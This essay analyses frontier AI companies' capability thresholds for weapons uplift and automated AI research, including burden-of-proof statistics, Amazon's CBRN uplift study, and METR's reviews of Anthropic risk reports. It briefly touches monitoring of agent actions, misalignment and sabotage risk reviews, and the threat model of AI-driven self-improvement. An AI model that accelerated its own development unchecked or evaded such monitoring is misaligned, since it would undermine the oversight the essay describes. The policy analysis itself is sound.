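In May 2026, Anthropic changed its biology threshold for novel weapons. Under version 3.0, from February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, create or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons had to have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

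The new test is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model to complete the whole project, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of these specialists. The harm now only has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

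The rewrite therefore lowered the bar for harm but narrowed the kind of help that counts. The table applies both wordings to hypothetical teams:

| What the model does | Potential harm | Version 3.0 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the specialist a team lacks | Far beyond COVID-19 | Crossed | Crossed |
| Replaces the specialist a team lacks | Comparable to COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |
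| Helps a team greatly, but the team still needs to recruit a specialist | Far beyond COVID-19 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Makes a team that already has a specialist much more likely to succeed | Far beyond COVID-19 | Crossed | Not crossed |

The new description doesn't cover novices, but a model that let a novice do all this would almost certainly let a well-resourced team do it too. The more important gap is that the new test doesn't count speeding up the work of teams that already have expertise. A state programme with its own leading specialists could gain a great deal from a model that did this.

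Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording explains why a model would be dangerous. If only a few hundred people can do something and most would refuse to help an attacker, a model that can replace them removes an important obstacle. "Functionally substitute" is also more specific than "significantly help", because evaluators can compare the model's work with that of specialists.

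Mowshowitz objects that the new version considers only one route to a novel weapon, in which a model substitutes for scarce expertise. He accepts this as a reasonable primary scenario but worries about excluding the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten teams have a specialist and each has a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year, while 40 teams have no specialist and no chance. A model that raises the first group's chance to 3% increases the expected number of attacks from 0.2 to 0.3 a year but doesn't cross the new threshold. A model that gives the other 40 teams a 2% chance adds 0.8 expected attacks a year. Anthropic's threshold covers the larger increase, but the smaller one could still be unacceptable when each attack might be as bad as COVID-19.

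The objection would also be stronger if scarce expertise were not the main barrier. A team with all the knowledge it needed might still lack the materials, the equipment or the ability to do the physical work. A model connected to an automated laboratory could help with some of these without replacing a leading specialist. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers part of this case with a separate condition for a model that completes the technical work without people.

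In both versions, Anthropic promises the same safeguards, which are at least as strong as those for known weapons and apply to a wider range of uses. The rewrite therefore affects when those safeguards become necessary. A model that greatly helps experts might still have strong protections because it has crossed the threshold for known weapons, but those protections might not cover experts' requests.

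Mowshowitz doubts that companies treat such wording literally. He expects a developer to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically has not. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, but thinks they should have much stronger reasons for doing so, particularly when a model is about to trigger a rule. If he is right, the wording does not reliably predict what a company will do, but outsiders can still compare the company's decisions with it.

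### Thresholds for automated AI research

The thresholds for automated AI research measure how much research work AI can do or how fast AI is improving, and don't mention an attacker.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated research. OpenAI would consider this reached if a research agent were better than any human scientist, or if a new generation of models arrived in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months.

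A model crosses Google's acceleration threshold when developers have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. This threshold can't give an early warning by itself, because the acceleration must already have happened. A model crosses Google's automation threshold when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

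Anthropic's threshold also has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If that staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would meet this condition. They would probably not meet Google's requirement of comparable cost. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic uses a test based on technical problems its staff have already solved, and thinks a model able to replace them would diagnose about 85% of these. Anthropic's best internal model reached 62.8%.

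#### Anthropic's doubling rule

Anthropic's other condition is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which it defines as a doubling of the pace. The company has revised this rule repeatedly. In February, the condition required a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under the current rule, the actual or expected pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

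Doubling the pace of progress squares the annual scale-up. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and become three times as efficient at using it, for a ninefold effective scale-up. At double that pace, they would make two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up.

If AI speeds up only efficiency gains and the computing supply still grows threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold for the total scale-up to reach 81-fold. Because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to make three years of efficiency gains in one. Doubling their rate of efficiency gains would produce only a 27-fold total scale-up, or 1.5 times the normal pace. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

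The rule is meant as an early warning. In the risk report that Mowshowitz reviews, Anthropic describes the most acute version of the threat as a thousandfold to ten-billionfold effective scale-up within a year. That would be roughly three to ten times the normal pace, given a ninefold baseline. OpenAI's fivefold pace would fall inside that range if progress counted in model generations is comparable. A developer that waited for OpenAI's sign of Critical automation could therefore already be in the situation Anthropic wants to anticipate.

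#### Steady progress

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified what happens if AI does much of the research but overall progress doesn't speed up. This could happen if other sources of progress dried up, for example because computing power became harder to obtain. In the table, 1 is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly:

| Pace from other sources | Pace added by AI | Total pace | Does it meet the doubling rule? |
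|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No, although progress would be half as fast without AI |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes, if the trend is likely to accelerate further |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | No, because AI did not cause the increase |

Anthropic wants the rule to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting models speed it up further. It argues that steady or slowing progress may stay that way as long as other causes of slowdown keep cancelling out the acceleration from AI.

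That condition may not last. Suppose the pace from other sources stays at 0.5 while AI's contribution starts at 0.5 and doubles each year. The total would rise from 1 to 1.5 after a year and 2.5 after two. The rule includes progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so the company can act before the total doubles, but only if it predicts the change.

The replacement condition closes only part of this gap. AI could do 90% of Anthropic's research while people remained essential for the other 10%. If progress stayed steady, neither condition would be met, even though people might understand much less about how new models were developed. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers some of that risk, since it applies to systems with extensive access inside AI companies.

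The companies do consider attackers when they choose safeguards. For models that reach its research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that neither malicious employees nor users, even those backed by leading states, could become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also wants controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive. Google recommends stronger protection of model weights at its research thresholds than at its misuse thresholds, because a thief with enough computing power could use the stolen model to build more capable ones.

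## From evidence to verdict: who bears the burden of proof

Once a developer has written a threshold, someone has to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. The evidence may neither rule in the capability, by showing that the model has it, nor rule it out, by showing that the model lacks it.

Suppose a trial has 50 people in each group, and three succeed without the model and seven with it. The gain is 8 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 20. Because that interval includes both zero and gains that would quadruple the success rate, the trial shows neither that the model helps nor that it is harmless.

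Two developers could agree completely about what the trial found and still make different decisions. One who wants proof of danger before acting would release this model without extra safeguards, while one who wants proof of safety would add them.

### How often a trial misses a real effect

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the model raises people's success rate from 5% to 15%. With 50 people per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 6 points, so a standard 5% test requires an observed difference of nearly 12 points. Because the true difference is only 10 points, the trial will detect it only about 38% of the time. About 140 people per group would raise the power to 80%, and about 230 would raise it to 95%.

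The table applies two rules to this trial. The harmless model leaves the success rate at 5%, and the dangerous one raises it to 15%.

| Rule | Chance of adding safeguards to the harmless model | Chance of leaving the dangerous model without them |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards only if the trial shows a gain | About 2.5% | 62% |
| Add safeguards unless the trial excludes a gain of 10 points | About 35% | About 2.5% |

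A developer who follows the first rule treats unnecessary safeguards as a worse mistake than a missed danger, and one who follows the second does the reverse. With 230 people per group, the choice would hardly matter, because the first rule would miss the dangerous model only 5% of the time and the second would almost never restrict the harmless one. The burden of proof therefore matters most when the evidence is weak, as it usually is for the rarest and most severe harms.

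### What each rule implies about the harm

The choice of rule also implies something about how bad the harm would be. Suppose the probability that a model is dangerous is q, and safeguards would prevent all the harm it might do. They are worth having when

q > cost of safeguards / harm prevented

The cost of safeguards should include what legitimate users lose when safeguards block them. If the total cost is $100 million and the harm would be $10 billion, safeguards are worth having whenever the probability of that harm is above 1%.

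A developer who adds safeguards only once it is 95% sure that a model is dangerous is acting as if the harm would be only about 5% larger than the cost of the safeguards. If it instead uses safeguards unless it is 95% sure that the model is safe, it is acting as if the harm would be 20 times the cost. A catastrophe may call for a stricter threshold. If the harm would be a thousand times the cost, the developer should be 99.9% sure that the model is safe before leaving out the safeguards.

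How sure anyone should be after a significance test depends partly on what was likely beforehand, so passing or failing a test at the 5% level doesn't by itself justify 95% confidence. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model is as dangerous as the one in the table. If the trial with 50 people per group then shows no significant gain, that chance falls only to about 14%. This is still far above 1%, so the developer in the example should add the safeguards even though the trial found no significant gain.

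The calculation can also favour release. If safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the required probability doubles, and if they would shut out many legitimate researchers, the loss may be very large. A developer can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before adopting more burdensome safeguards.

### Amazon's study

In July 2026, Amazon researchers published an unusually explicit standard for concluding that a model provides uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unreleased model helped people with limited training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most of the 527 participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. The nuclear scenario had no minimum coursework requirement. Participants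 played a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear scenario and a lone actor with $7,500 in the other three.

Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people:

- One group wrote plans using only the internet, then revised them on a second day with the model.
- Another wrote plans using only the internet and did not return.
- The third wrote plans with the model from the start.

Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. To count as material uplift, an increase on at least one measure had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. The model had to meet both criteria twice, once for people writing a plan and again for people revising one.

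Gupta and colleagues also set three supporting criteria. At least 10% of the sampled material had to reach expert level, more than 70% of the plans written with the model had to involve practical technical instruction, and the plans had to look reliable enough compared with real past plots. An overall verdict of uplift required meeting every criterion.

| Domain | Expert-level ratings (threshold 10%) | Rated chance of delivery (threshold) | Material uplift |
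|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | No |

Expert-level ratings passed their threshold in all four domains, but only the radiological domain met the standard for material uplift. The ratings describe the quality of the model's help, not uplift, so a developer that relied on them alone would have found danger in all four.

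#### How requiring every condition raises the bar

Suppose the model really improves plans by exactly a tenth of the scale. Random error will push the observed gain below a tenth about half the time, no matter how many people take part. If the observed gain has to reach a tenth for both writing and revising, and the errors are unrelated, the model will pass only about a quarter of the time.

The significance test makes this harder. Gupta and colleagues divided the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, to reduce the risk of finding uplift by chance in a study with many measures. Suppose there are 20 comparisons, 45 people wrote plans with the model and 90 wrote them without it, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of a fifth of the scale. A true gain of a tenth of the scale would then be significant on a given measure about 39% of the time. If a gain in revision were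 equally likely to be significant, the model would pass both tests about 15% of the time. An increase on any one measure is enough to pass, so the chance is higher if the model improves several. With a true gain of a fifth of the scale, the model would pass both almost every time.

On these assumptions, the study would rarely miss a large improvement on both tasks, but could easily miss one close to its threshold. A "no" in the table means that the study did not show uplift, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

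Requiring uplift in both writing and revising also affects which attackers the standard covers. Someone starting from nothing needs help writing a plan, while someone who already has one needs help revising it. A model that greatly helped only one of them would not meet the standard. This is a realistic possibility, because Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift went in opposite directions in at least one domain. In the chemical domain, the model improved some operational aspects of existing plans but gave no technical uplift.

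Both results are still useful, because nobody in the study revised a plan without the model. People who scored higher on the second day may simply have benefited from four more hours of work. The comparison between people who wrote plans with and without the model doesn't have this problem.

The reliability thresholds are higher for chemical and biological plans than for radiological ones. Gupta and colleagues based them mostly on the share of known plots that led to the use of a weapon, which was 214 of 387 for chemical plots but only 3 of 42 for radiological ones. The radiological plans had a rated chance of success of 23%, which would have failed the chemical and biological thresholds. Past plots also varied in ambition, while the participants' chemical, biological and radiological scenarios all aimed at a hundred or more casualties. The fact that small attacks often succeeded in the past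 is a poor reason to require a high chance of success before worrying about large ones.

The reliability criterion has a basis in Amazon's policy, which refers to a model that lets non-experts "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. An attacker who can make many attempts and needs only one success would not need that reliability. But a lone actor with $7,500 probably can't afford many attempts, so the criterion suits the person in the scenario better than a large group of such people.

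Participants wrote plans that nobody carried out, so the experts judged what would probably happen, with no outcomes to check against. They also rated each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. Multiplying the stage ratings together requires this, but it gives a plan credit for later stages that its author might never reach.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training data to counter the uplift it had found and updating its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. Amazon was right to act on the finding before the wider release. But a standard for ruling a risk in is lenient for a retest, which the developer uses to show that a known problem is gone. The model could pass because the safeguards worked or because the retest was too small to detect any remaining uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues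 recommend testing whether the result excludes a gain large enough to matter, which would distinguish these two cases.

### Two decisions made without proof of danger

Anthropic and OpenAI have each strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. The decisions concerned different dangers, and the uncertainty lasted much longer in one case.

#### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block help with certain weapons-related tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes this as a precaution. Because test results had improved, the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific backgrounds.

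Anthropic had some evidence of uplift from its planning trials, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Each condition had only eight to ten people. Anthropic applied the new safeguards only to Opus 4.

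An earlier laboratory pilot did not settle the matter. Anthropic saw no uplift among its eight participants, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without the model. Eight people are far too few to rule out uplift, and a model can't improve much on a task that people already complete without it. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested.

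Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic was still uncertain, writing that biology was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high. A larger laboratory trial had not resolved this, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

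Anthropic acted on its own models when it could not rule out a danger. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would also help convince governments and other companies to act, but it concluded that its uncertainty made a weak case for this. A government restricting a whole industry may reasonably want more proof than a company restricting one product. But if every government waits for that proof, and trials always finish too late to provide it, only companies that choose to be cautious will have safeguards.

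The cost of the safeguards also matters. Anthropic found that it could introduce ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost, but warned that some of the protections it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. By the earlier formula, a probability of danger high enough to justify the cheaper safeguards might not justify the more expensive ones unless the harm were also larger.

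Precaution protects people only if the safeguards work. According to a blog post on cybersecurity, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and revised its view of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A company that can't rule out a dangerous capability has to show that its safeguards work instead, which is also hard.

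#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was uncertain for less than four weeks whether Astra had Critical cyber capability. It announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule this out, a conclusion it had reached the night before based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It tightened its controls without waiting for a firmer result. It paused work that didn't meet the new requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent for risky actions, including during training and evaluation.

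By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. The rating it published with the model two days later was therefore a finding that Astra had the capability, and no longer only a failure to rule it out. The evidence included expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system, described in InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

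In cybersecurity, an expert can safely test for a dangerous capability by giving a model a real program on an isolated machine and seeing whether it breaks in. One success proves that the model can do that task. Biologists can't ethically run the equivalent test, so a model's biological capabilities can stay ambiguous for much longer. Even in cybersecurity, a few exploits don't prove that a model meets OpenAI's whole Critical definition, which refers to many hardened systems, so the company still had to judge how far its examples would generalise.

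OpenAI was probably right to announce early, given the evidence it had. If Astra had turned out not to have Critical abilities, the company would have lost some weeks of internal work. If it had waited until September, it would have spent those weeks developing a model with Critical abilities under controls it considered inadequate.

### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Developers can avoid some of these last-minute decisions by setting an alert threshold below the level they consider dangerous, as Google does. The buffer between the two has to cover how much models might improve before the next assessment and how much more an attacker might get out of a model than the evaluators did.

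Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can score 60% on a test, scores rise by four percentage points a month, and the developer tests every six months. Scores could rise by 24 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 36%. If attackers can also get scores eight points higher than the evaluators can, the threshold should be no higher than 28%.

With an alert threshold of 50%, a model that scored 49% would not trigger an alert. At the same pace, its successors would pass 60% within three months and stay above it for another three before anyone tested them. If progress doubled to eight points a month, the developer would need either a 56-point buffer or a test every three months. The buffer would lower the alert threshold to 4%, which almost any model would cross, so testing more often is the better choice.

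Google may run its early warning evaluations more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress suggests that the buffer is too small. The thresholds can also draw on expert assessments, so they need not be single scores.

An alert threshold works like a screening test in medicine. It should flag nearly every dangerous model, and some false alarms are acceptable because experts will look more closely at each model it flags. Crossing the threshold is a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that the model has the capability. Gupta and colleagues recommend the same distinction between preliminary signals and confirmed findings.

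Under Google's policy, the burden of proof shifts when a model reaches a critical capability level. If an assessment finds that the model has not reached one, Google considers the risk acceptable for further development and release, so someone has to find evidence of danger before the process restricts anything. Once the model has reached one, the assessment of the remaining risk draws on a safety case, so the people who want to release the model have to argue that it is safe enough.

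The most difficult stage is between the alert threshold and the critical level, when experts may reset the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has become too easy, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones. But raising the threshold without new evidence would shrink the buffer as models approach the critical level. In the example above, a developer that moved the threshold from 28% to 45% should be able to explain what it learned that showed 28% was too cautious. The absence of harm after a model crossed 28% would be a poor explanation, since no harm is expected at that level.

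Even a well-designed buffer gives little warning if abilities jump. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and was already using Astra internally when it found that it could not rule out Critical for that model. The framework requires Critical safeguards during development, so a useful warning would have had to come earlier.

### When an outside reviewer disagrees with the argument

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence.

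Anthropic argued in a report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but said in May that the report did not adequately support it. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse response options, and had found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

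If few people answer a survey, it can rule out very little, even when nobody reports a danger. If 15 randomly chosen employees all said that a model couldn't replace a researcher, up to 18% of their colleagues might still think it could, and even one missing answer matters in a sample that small.

METR also objected that Anthropic had argued mainly that the model could not fully automate research, when AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Better survey data would not have answered this objection, because the survey was evidence for a narrower claim than Anthropic needed. METR kept the objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make.

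With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is informative because many people were using the model by then, but it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model.

METR does not routinely make this kind of criticism. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that a different report on Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly but could be improved in places with further analysis.

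#### Running out of difficult tests

A reviewer can also fail to rule out a capability because the tests are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit. It would have needed harder tasks to do so by testing alone.

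METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It relied on other evidence, such as the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 had also sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but the judgement depends on the trend continuing, and the trend can't rule out a jump like the one OpenAI reported with Astra.

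*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because the company's best task-based tests had become too easy.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar conclusion about misaligned models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic will eventually need better evidence about what its models are inclined to do.

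#### An estimate just below the threshold

The clearest dispute about the burden of proof concerns Anthropic's doubling rule for AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

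An estimate of 1.97 can't show that the true value is below two unless it is extremely precise. If the standard error were, hypothetically, 0.15, there would be about a 42% chance that the true value was above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but not to a negligible level. "Not yet" is a fair summary only if the burden is on proving that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the evidence is far too weak to prove that it hasn't.

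The purpose of the threshold favours the second standard, because the threshold is supposed to give an early warning and waiting for proof would delay it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because the threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low.

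Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, especially for a company worried about the pace of progress. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about them. Another qualified reviewer might weigh the same evidence differently.

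Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that talk of verifying companies' claims about risk is premature, because companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly addresses this by dividing its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. A reviewer can say that the evidence for this is too weak, as Jurkovic and colleagues did for the section as a whole, but it is much harder to say what observation would show the claim to be false.
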